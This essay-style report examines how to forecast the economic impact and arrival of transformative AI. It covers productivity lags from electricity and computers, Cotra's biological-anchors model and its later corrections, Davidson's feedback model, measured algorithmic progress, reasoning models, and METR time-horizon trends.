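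Private forecasters were no quicker to recognize the acceleration. Those in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, kept their estimate of long-run productivity growth at 1.5% until 2000 and then raised it to about 2.5%. The faster growth had begun about five years earlier and lasted only about four more. Extrapolating from past growth made them late, and anyone who kept extrapolating the faster rate after 2004 overestimated growth.

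Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, suspected a change much earlier. In August 1992, his staff put trend productivity growth at 1% a year. He asked whether it might be higher, and David Stockton, a senior staff economist, replied that he "wouldn't bet on it". Stockton had good reason to be cautious, because output per hour usually jumps as an economy recovers from a recession, and in the early 1980s many people had mistaken such a jump for a lasting improvement. That December, Greenspan suggested that businesses finally had the software to make good use of their computers. But Anderson and Kliesen date the lasting acceleration to about 1995, so a forecaster who acted on Greenspan's hunch immediately would have been roughly three years early.

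The official data did not settle the argument. Productivity figures published in 1995 and 1996 fitted the council's low forecast, and economists saw the acceleration clearly only after later revisions, partly because the national accounts did not treat business spending on software as investment until October 1999. Greenspan cited David's work in a 1994 speech and again to the committee in December 1995, when he thought it would take five to ten years to know whether he was right. In the meantime he paid more attention to profits, individual industries and what executives told him.

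Anderson and Kliesen's *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth* points to another clue, a rise in orders for high-tech equipment in 1993 despite a sluggish economy. Firms evidently expected the equipment to pay off. Some economists remained doubtful for years, and in 2000 Robert Gordon argued that productivity had not accelerated in nearly 90% of the economy. The recession of 2001 changed many minds because productivity growth rose when it would normally have fallen. That June, in a Federal Reserve (2001) speech, an official called the acceleration dramatic and linked it largely to information technology.

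### The productivity J-curve

Greenspan also complained that the statistics did not count in-house training as an investment, although it made firms more valuable. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson built a theory around this kind of uncounted investment. To use a new general-purpose technology well, firms have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and rewrite procedures. This work costs money now and pays off later, just as a new machine does. But statisticians count the machine as output when it is built and mostly miss the new procedures.

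Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each making one unit a year. For four years, five of them stop making goods and reorganize the firm instead. Their work is worth five units a year, so by the end the firm has built up 20 units' worth of better procedures. If these earn a return of 15%, they add three units a year to output once the five go back to making goods.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganizing | Measured output | Output including reorganization |
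|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 to 4 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 103 | 103 |

Measured output per worker falls 5% in the first year, stays there, and then jumps 8.4% in year five. On a graph, this dip and rise form a J. If we count the reorganization as output, output never falls, and the final rise is only 3%. Measured TFP also ends up 3% higher, but that gain is the return on the uncounted investment in reorganization.

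Measured growth is too low while hidden investment is rising and too high while it is falling. A firm that always kept five workers on reorganization would have lower measured output, but this would not keep lowering its growth rate. So measured growth should dip when firms first rush to adopt a technology and be overstated later, when they cut back on reorganizing and benefit from the results.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investments tied to computer hardware and software would put US TFP 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. These investments have no price of their own, so they inferred their value partly from how far firms' stock market values exceeded the value of their measured assets. But share prices can also be high because investors are too optimistic or because a firm has little competition, so the estimate is less precise than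 it looks.

The J-curve explains only part of the delay, because it covers only output that firms produced but statisticians missed. A factory in 1910 that used a motor to turn its old shafts actually produced little more than before. During a wave of AI spending, forecasters cannot tell from weak productivity figures alone whether firms are building something valuable or wasting their money. Greenspan thought firms were doing both with computers.

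### Could AI spread faster?

Because AI is software, a firm with computers and an internet connection can start using a new model the day it is released, without replacing a building or taking down shafts. AI can also help firms adopt it by writing the code that connects it to their records, drafting new procedures and training staff. If it does, the five workers in the J-curve example might finish in one year instead of four.

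Historical data give this argument some support. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones, a pattern AI would continue.

Comin and Hobijn's adoption lag, however, measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country. According to Devine, Edison first sold electric power in 1882, and an American factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. The surge in productivity began 36 years later. A technology can therefore arrive very quickly and still take decades to produce an economic gain.

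Manufacturers also had help adopting electric motors. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend them motors and do the engineering and installation for free, since few of them knew how to get the gains on their own. This probably sped up adoption, but unit drive still did not become the usual system until after the First World War. AI could help firms adopt it much more than Detroit Edison's engineers could, and it could help every firm at once. Managers would still have to decide who is responsible for mistakes, which jobs to change and whether to scrap a system that works.

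Fast adoption can also bring a smaller gain, as it did in Britain. British factories electrified later than American ones but faster, since they could copy methods Americans had already worked out, and they had caught up by the end of the 1930s. Yet TFP growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suggest several reasons, including schooling. American high schools were producing workers who could readily learn new routines, while British apprenticeships were declining with little to replace them. Britain also lost export markets in the 1920s, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of electrification.

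How long firms take to reorganize matters as much to annual growth as how much they gain. If AI eventually raises output per hour by a factor of 1 + g, and the gain spreads evenly over N years, then

**extra growth a year ≈ ln(1 + g) / N**

A 25% productivity gain adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth if it is spread over thirty years, 2.2 points over ten, and 4.5 points over five. The thirty-year effect might be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the data, while the five-year effect would roughly triple the recent US growth rate of 2.2%.

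Nobody knows how long the delay will be for AI. Electricity took 36 years from the first factory motor to the start of the surge, and computers took about 25 years from the microprocessor, but two cases are too few to establish a trend. David and Wright warned against predicting the computer's future from the dynamo's past. David's *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his 1990 paper, stresses that the move from one technology to another depends on the particular path an economy takes. The starting date is also uncertain. A 25-year wait would end in 2037 if counted from AlexNet in 2012, and in 2045 if counted from GPT-3 in 2020.

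## Biological anchors and later models: forecasting AI from the growth of compute

Any such count of years needs a forecast of when AI will be capable enough to change how most firms work. The most influential attempt to forecast that date from computing trends is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft she wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked when a developer could first afford the compute to train a single model with that effect. She estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, and then how quickly that amount would become affordable.

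### How much compute the training would take

Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and estimated how much computing went into producing it. That estimate depends on what counts as the brain's training, so she used six reference points, or anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of her report, gives the median for each anchor and the weight she put on it.

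| Anchor | What training would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's compute from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-level compute, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
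| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with a tiny worm's nervous system performing 10⁴ FLOP a second. That comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons. For the lifetime anchor, she assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years. She raised this roughly a thousandfold, partly because AI models need much more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading.

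The three horizon anchors carry 65% of the weight and use a formula:

**training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples**

A subjective second is the time a model needs to process what a person takes in during one second, such as three or four words of text. Cotra thought a transformative model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. She called the number of subjective seconds per example the effective horizon length. It measures how much experience is needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse, which might be seconds for customer service but years for a skill that evolution shaped over generations. With an eight-hour horizon (3 × 10⁴ seconds) and 10¹⁴ examples, training takes 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, since she found anything from one second to several years plausible.

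### When a developer could afford it

Cotra projected three trends from 2025 onward. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the compute required, up to a total reduction of 100-fold to 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor.

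Together these gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

### Where a breakthrough fits

Cotra distinguished steady algorithmic progress from a breakthrough that takes training from impossible to feasible. Her halving times describe only steady progress, and the model does not represent breakthroughs separately. Its estimates of the compute needed for training span 13 orders of magnitude, but each trend follows a single smooth path. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, thought these single paths made the model overconfident. He wanted the rates to be uncertain and to change over time.

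Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky acknowledged on his blog, Cold Takes, that a new kind of algorithm, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could bring transformative AI much sooner for reasons "essentially not modeled" in her report. Epoch AI notes that she also left out new kinds of hardware, such as optical computing.

Cotra also used the rarity of jumps in technology as evidence. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because it implied that a developer might soon raise world economic growth from 3% a year to 30% without passing through the rates in between, and because companies could already have afforded training runs close to the required size. She also assigned roughly zero probability to 10²³ FLOP being enough and reduced the probabilities for amounts up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. Her caution seems reasonable given how few jumps AI Impacts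 found, but it means that the model's low odds of a sudden arrival are partly an assumption.

### If algorithms improve three times as fast

A simplified version of the model with only the medium-horizon anchor shows how much the date depends on algorithms. Suppose the largest training run of 2025 used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is EPRI's estimate for Grok 3. The 3 × 10³⁴ required is 75 million times as much, or about 26.2 doublings. At Cotra's rates, spending adds 0.5 doublings a year and cheaper compute adds 0.4, both counted from 2025. Algorithms add another 0.5 a year, counted from 2020 because the requirement assumes 2020 algorithms. If t is the number of years after 2025, then

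**0.9t + 0.5(t + 5) = 26.2**

so t is about 17 and training becomes affordable in 2042. (Cotra's overall median is later, partly because some anchors require far more compute.) If algorithms improve three times as fast, the 0.5 becomes 1.5, t falls to about 8, and the date moves to 2033.

That nine-year change disappears if we include Cotra's ceiling on algorithmic progress, which for this anchor was 1,000-fold, or ten doublings. The 2033 date needs about 19 doublings from algorithms. With a limit of ten, spending and cheaper compute have to supply the other 16, which takes until 2043. The date is the same at either speed because algorithms reach the ceiling before 2043 in both cases. A forecaster who expects a breakthrough in algorithms therefore has to say whether it raises the speed of progress, the ceiling or both.

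At Cotra's combined rate of 1.4 doublings a year, a sudden, one-off tenfold improvement in chips or algorithms (3.3 doublings) would bring the date forward by 2.4 years, as long as no ceiling applies.

### Which input was most wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, checks the forecast using a comparison by John Crox based on Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year. This is faster than Cotra's long-run rates imply, presumably because she expected spending to rise rapidly before 2025. Effective compute actually grew 10.7x a year, combining 3.6x from physical compute with 3.0x from algorithms.

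The largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra had assumed would improve by only about 1.3x a year. This error accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in growth on a logarithmic scale. Longer training runs, which neither model included, probably explain much of the rest.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied chiefly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimize for a system nobody has built, and because such a system might require advances in several separate skills. Her estimate would have been too low even without that adjustment, since later research found much faster progress on hard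 tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

With the measured rates, the simplified calculation gives 2030. Crox got the same year when he put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model. But at 3x a year from 2020, algorithmic progress would pass Cotra's 1,000-fold ceiling in 2026, so the 2030 date depends on both a higher ceiling and a faster rate. The 3x figure is uncertain because measured algorithmic progress depends on the scale at which developers train.

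Other inputs can push the date later. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* used estimates from superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-term questions, who had taken part in a forecasting tournament. With their inputs, Cotra's model gave only about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Their direct estimate was 3.75%, so they evidently did not trust the model even with their own numbers in it. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, recalls getting an earlier date, a median of around 2030, when he put his preferred values into Cotra's spreadsheet.

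### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's model leaves out AI's ability to speed up its own development, which Davidson added. In his model, AI takes over more of the work of AI research and chip design as effective compute grows. Algorithms and chips then improve faster, which raises effective compute further.

Suppose the 26.2 doublings in the earlier example start at 1.4 a year, and every five doublings make AI useful enough to raise the pace by a quarter. The first five doublings take 3.6 years, and the fifth group of five takes 1.5. All 26.2 take about 12 years instead of the 19 they would take at a constant pace, although no single invention causes a jump. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra moved her own estimate to 2040 partly because she had read his work, according to blog posts collected under the title *Ajeya Cotra*, so the 2043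 and 2040 dates are not independent evidence.

The feedback does not increase the time that a one-off breakthrough saves. In the example, a sudden 32-fold gain skips five doublings. At the start this saves 3.6 years, the same as without feedback, but after twenty doublings it saves only 1.5 years, because AI-assisted research would soon have made the same gain anyway. A breakthrough could save more time if it permanently sped up research.

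Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed both models for the research organization RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked and revised it. In Davidson's model, under a wide range of assumptions, AI could go from slightly speeding up research to fully replacing researchers within a few years. But the results depend mostly on how quickly AI takes over research tasks and how many it can eventually do, and nobody knows either with much confidence.

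### The AI Futures Project: measured tasks instead of brains

The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group estimates the effective compute this requires from AI's performance on real tasks, using time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. This differs from Cotra's effective horizon, which describes training data. A model could learn from very short examples and still complete long tasks.

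Suppose current systems can do ten-hour tasks, an automated coder needs a horizon of one working month (160 hours), and each doubling of the horizon takes three times as much effective compute. Reaching 160 hours takes four doublings, or 81 times today's effective compute, which would take 1.9 years at growth of 10x a year. If the coder instead needs a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours), it takes 3.6 years. Requiring a horizon more than twelve times as long therefore delays the automated coder by less than two years, even before counting any help from AI. The group guessed that AI would begin to seriously speed up its own development when its horizon reached between a few weeks and a few months.

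The group's published medians have moved both later and earlier. In April 2025, two versions of its model gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. One of the forecasters chose 2030 for that milestone, to allow for the model being wrong, and 2031 for AI that could match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By July 2025, after corrections to the model, that forecaster had moved the date for expert-level AI to 2033. In mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave slightly earlier dates than the group's previous update. The forecasters were also somewhat more confident because they had improved the model and gathered better evidence.

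### Does the brain tell forecasters anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, objected to using biological anchors at all. Engineers could build an airplane in 1920 but not in 1900, because in between they had learned how to make one fly. Measuring the energy a bird uses would not have predicted when they would learn. According to *Bio Anchors*, an archived summary of the dispute, Yudkowsky thought Cotra had allowed for ordinary progress in algorithms but not for an unpredictable change of approach that makes AI much easier to build.

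Astral Codex Ten replies that no such change had happened by early 2026. AI had advanced mostly through more compute and better versions of familiar methods, as Cotra had expected. The clearest recent break in trend was a faster rise in time horizons from about 2024, when models began to use more compute while answering. Genewein and colleagues also attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes. This suggests that progress has been smooth so far, but a few years of data are weak evidence about the chance of a new approach over the next twenty.

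Astral Codex Ten also argues that the strangest anchors hardly mattered, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out. Keeping only the human brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's dates. This weakens the complaint about worms and evolution but supports part of Yudkowsky's point, because the date then depends mostly on growth rates. A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by 2.4 years at Cotra's rates and by about one year at the measured rates.

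Yudkowsky had a better sense than Cotra of which way her forecast would be wrong. He expected AI before the 2050s because he thought either the existing approach would work sooner than she expected or researchers would find a better one in the meantime. So far, the existing approach seems to be working sooner.

Sarma and colleagues think the main strength of these models is that they use measurable quantities and state their assumptions openly. This allowed Crox to find the error involving algorithmic progress. But small changes in the assumptions can move the forecast by decades, and nobody has systematically replicated either Cotra's model or Davidson's. Extrapolation also cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

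The date these models forecast, even if correct, is different from the date when output per hour rises. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

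## The transformer and reasoning models: sudden steps in computing efficiency

Even after correcting Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress, forecasters have to decide whether that progress was gradual or came in a few large steps. If it came from hundreds of small improvements, they can reasonably extend the past rate, and no single invention matters much. If a few inventions produced most of the gain, the past rate is an average over rare steps, and the next step could come next year or in fifteen years.

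### A smooth average

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected test results for 231 language models and fitted a formula that uses a model's size, the amount of text it trained on and its publication date to predict how well it guesses the next word. Newer models did better than older ones of the same size, and the formula converts that improvement into saved compute. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. It fell about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. (Later papers often quote the figure for 2012 to 2023.) Physical compute grew about a millionfold from 2014 to 2023, so it contributed more to better performance.

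The most famous invention of the period is the transformer, a neural network design from 2017 that now underlies nearly all language models. Earlier networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), processed a passage one word at a time and kept a running summary. A transformer compares all the words with one another directly. Ho and colleagues estimated that it cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. By this estimate, the transformer was a real but modest step, equal on a logarithmic scale to about a fifth of the period's 22,000-fold gain, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

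The smoothness was partly an assumption, though, because the formula made efficiency grow at a constant rate and so could not distinguish fast years from slow ones. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change once, progress looked clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before, but the other cutoff years they tried made little difference. They also cautioned that their data did not directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold.

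### Replacing the parts one at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper by MIT researchers, tested the inventions directly with ablation experiments. The researchers built a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy.

| Improvement | Compute saved |
|---|---|
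| Rescaling signals before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87x |
| A better rule for adjusting the model during training | 1.67x |
| A better way to keep track of word order | 1.44x |
| A better formula inside each artificial neuron | 1.17x |
| A better schedule for the size of the adjustments | Under 1.05x |

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the move from the LSTM to an early transformer, gives 21.7x, but when the researchers compared the complete modern transformer with the LSTM, they found only 7.9x. They suggest that a Model T engine might likewise run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Swapping single parts therefore exaggerates each one's contribution. Including rough published figures for three things they could not test well (better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces,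 and networks that use only part of themselves for each word) brings the total to about 76x. The 22,000x estimate is still about 290 times larger.

To look for the missing gain, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A tenfold increase in compute cut the avoidable part of a transformer's error by 19% and an LSTM's by 14%. To match a transformer, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute at an easy accuracy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. Extrapolating these trends to the scale of 2017's models gives a factor of about 77. Inventions made after 2017 hardly changed the rate at which error fell with more compute.

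A second invention, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, also became more valuable with scale. A widely used rule from 2020 implied that a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model about 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that both should grow about tenfold. Following the old rule wastes little compute in a small run but more and more as runs grow.

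*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates to a typical 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and attributes a 352-fold efficiency gain to the transformer and a 3.7-fold gain to the Chinchilla rule. The other changes it counts together give a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied, these come to about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose gains depend on the size of the training budget, account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

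### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose a new design needs a tenth of the old one's compute at the scale of this year's largest training runs, and its advantage doubles whenever compute grows eightfold. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 4x a year, it grows eightfold every 18 months, so the new design's advantage in those runs doubles every 18 months.

| Years after the invention | Size of largest run | Saving over the old design |
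|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10x |
| 1.5 | 8 | 20x |
| 3 | 64 | 40x |
| 4.5 | 512 | 80x |
| 6 | 4,096 | 160x |

Someone who compared each year's largest model with the old design would conclude that algorithms had improved 59% a year for six years, although nobody had invented anything since year zero. A laboratory that kept training at the original scale would have gained 10x once and nothing afterwards. If the advantage grows as compute to the power p, and compute multiplies by g each year, then

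**apparent algorithmic progress = gᵖ a year**

In the example, p is 1/3, so if growth in compute slowed from 4x to 1.5x a year, apparent progress would fall from 59% to 14% a year.

Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1x a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever-larger transformers, all with the same modern design. Their efficiency rises about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but does not rise at all compared with an ordinary transformer. A developer who already uses transformers can therefore expect no yearly rise in efficiency from making them larger.

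### Was the transformer a discontinuity?

The transformer passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold only if we leave its own contribution out of the earlier rate of progress. Ho and colleagues estimated a rate of about 2.8x a year, which includes that contribution, and at that rate a 77-fold saving equals 4.2 years of progress. Changes that did not depend on scale gave a 2.6-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or 9% a year, and at that rate the same saving would have taken about 50 years. Including the rough estimates for data and text splitting shortens this to 19 years.

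The same choice affects forecasts. A forecaster who extends 3x a year for fifteen years has already assumed that inventions like the transformer will keep arriving at about the past rate. Adding a separate gain for another such invention counts it twice. If none arrives, the 3x rate is too high.

A scale-dependent invention may also be hard to recognize, because researchers usually try ideas in small experiments, where it can look ordinary. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can even be more efficient than transformers at small scales. The next such design might already exist in a paper that few people have read, without having been tested at a large enough scale. AI systems that do AI research would face the same problem if they had to rely on small experiments.

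The evidence that a few inventions dominated depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest models in the MIT experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 budget is about 100,000 times as large. Making the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller changes the total from 3,360x to as little as 485x or as much as 35,860x, even if the lines still pass through the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments also left out changes in training data.

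The two inventions' share of the gain is more robust than the total, since they accounted for most of it under every slope the researchers tried. Ho and colleagues probably credited the transformer with less because their main formula gave it nearly the same advantage at all scales (6.6x at 10²² FLOP and 7.2x at 10²⁵). The formula would have counted any growth in that advantage as part of the yearly trend. They also tried versions in which the slope changed over time, and these predicted unseen results almost as well, so their data could not show which version was right.

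The small improvements may matter for more than the computing they save, because several make training more stable. Without them, developers might not have managed the huge training runs in which the transformer's advantage shows. Still, progress up to 2023 seems better described as a few large steps than as hundreds of equal small ones.

### Reasoning models

Unlike earlier models, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini of September 2024, were trained through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In this training, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer. Writing out the intermediate steps takes more compute for each question.

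*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in initial training compute, or 1.4 years of growth at the recent pace. This is not a saving in the way the transformer was, because reasoning models use extra compute for every answer, and the user pays for it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the four measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

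Epoch AI's fitted lines for the Epoch Capabilities Index separate the initial jump from the faster growth that followed. The reasoning trend began in September 2024 at 137.3 points, when the older trend stood at about 132.6. That 4.7-point jump was worth about nine months of progress at the older pace of roughly 6 points a year. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, while the older line, if extended, would have reached about 144. The jump accounts for about a quarter of that 18-point gap and the steeper slope for the rest, so a forecaster who had included the jump but assumed the old slope would have missed most of it.

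Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, with the break in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released a reasoning model in September. The early date may partly reflect the method, which required the trend lines before and after the break to meet. If capabilities jumped in September, the best continuous line would have to bend earlier to reach the higher level. The separate line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the older line around February 2024. The 90% interval for the break is wide, from March 2023 to August 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that a real acceleration might be more gradual than any single break.

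Another objection is that a steady advance could look like an acceleration if points at the top of the index are easier to gain than points lower down. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The scale does not explain everything, because time horizons, which are measured in ordinary units of time, also began to grow faster in 2024. But both the index and time horizons rely heavily on programming tasks.

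The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study showed no acceleration. In this test, models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in training. The measure also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the study could have missed an acceleration. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Much office work is of this kind, so the faster pace may not hold across the whole economy.

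### A one-year test of two trends

When METR first published its time horizons in March 2025, they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model was then Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, puts its horizon at 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 346 days later. A doubling every 207 days (just under seven months) gives 1.67 doublings in that time:

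**60 minutes × 2¹·⁶⁷ ≈ 3.2 hours**

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, nearly four times as long. The slower trend would have reached 12 hours about thirteen months later.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Long-run trend | 3.2 hours |
| 109 days | Models since 2024, original tasks | 9 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, larger task set | 15 hours |
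| 97 days | Rate implied by the result | About 12 hours |

Nobody could have used the two faster rates in February 2025, because METR calculated them from models released up to November 2025. But METR's original report did mention that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, according to the post *METR time horizons now 10x/year*. Doubling times of three and five months would have given forecasts of about 14 and 5 hours. Only six data points supported the suggestion, so keeping the long-run trend was reasonable, but a range covering both the trend and the shorter doubling times would have been better.

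Even forecasters who allowed for some acceleration were too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* records one forecaster's median guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026, above the roughly 20 hours implied by the long-run trend. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, when almost eleven months of the year remained, and one more doubling would reach that guess.

METR also revised the measured figure in March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its statistical model. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier ones by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, gives the original estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours. The 89-day trend would have matched that almost exactly. However, the 60-minute starting point and the 89-day rate both predate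 the correction. Because the correction lowered recent models' horizons most, a corrected trend would be somewhat slower.

The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* observes that the model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but on none lasting two to four hours, so a smooth curve fits its results poorly. Even starting from 106 minutes, the long-run trend would have given 5.6 hours for February 2026, less than half the measured figure.

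METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. Its larger set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the set is nearly saturated, because the best models already complete most of it. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, close to the most that METR can measure. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's results show the trend over several years but are too noisy to show it over shorter periods. A single comparison between two models is therefore weak evidence for any exact doubling time, but better evidence that the doubling time had fallen below seven months.

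As one of the researchers behind the measure explains in a note from METR (2026), the hours in a time horizon are how long a task takes a person, not how long an AI can work alone, because an AI usually finishes much faster. The horizon also assumes only a 50% success rate, so a firm that needs 99% reliability could not hand over twelve-hour jobs to a system with a twelve-hour horizon.

The faster progress may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute. Suppose that share starts at 1% and quadruples each year. It reaches 64% after three years and cannot quadruple again, so from then on the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow little faster than training compute as a whole. If the extra speed came from reinforcement learning's growing share, it would end once that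 share stopped growing. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no clear slowdown up to June 2026, when new records were still close to the trend line of 14 points a year.

### DeepSeek's models: a jump for one company

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on 20 January 2025. Many people saw them as a sudden breakthrough in efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, using nearly 2.8 million hours of chip time. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost about $5.5 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments.

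OpenAI's GPT-4, released 21 months before V3, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about six times as much as V3. Under Ho and colleagues' trend, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of 6.4 in that time. V3's saving was about that large, but V3 also scored 7 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so its true gain in efficiency was larger.

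A closer comparison is Qwen2-72B, which the Chinese company Alibaba trained with 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and released in June 2024. V3 came out less than seven months later, used only slightly more compute, and scored 8 points higher, a gain that would have taken over a year at the pace of the time. This suggests that V3 was ahead of the trend among models with known training compute. Leading American companies rarely publish their training compute, so they may already have had similar methods.

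In capability, V3 was not ahead. It scored 133.1, about a point below the trend line for the best models without reasoning.

R1 was trained from V3, so comparing the two shows the effect of reasoning training unusually clearly. Epoch AI estimates that the added training raised total compute by about 18%. The score rose from 133.1 to 139.7 in 25 days, a gain that would take about 13 months at 6 points a year. METR's measure shows a smaller gain, from 18 to 27 minutes, and the intervals for the two models overlap widely.

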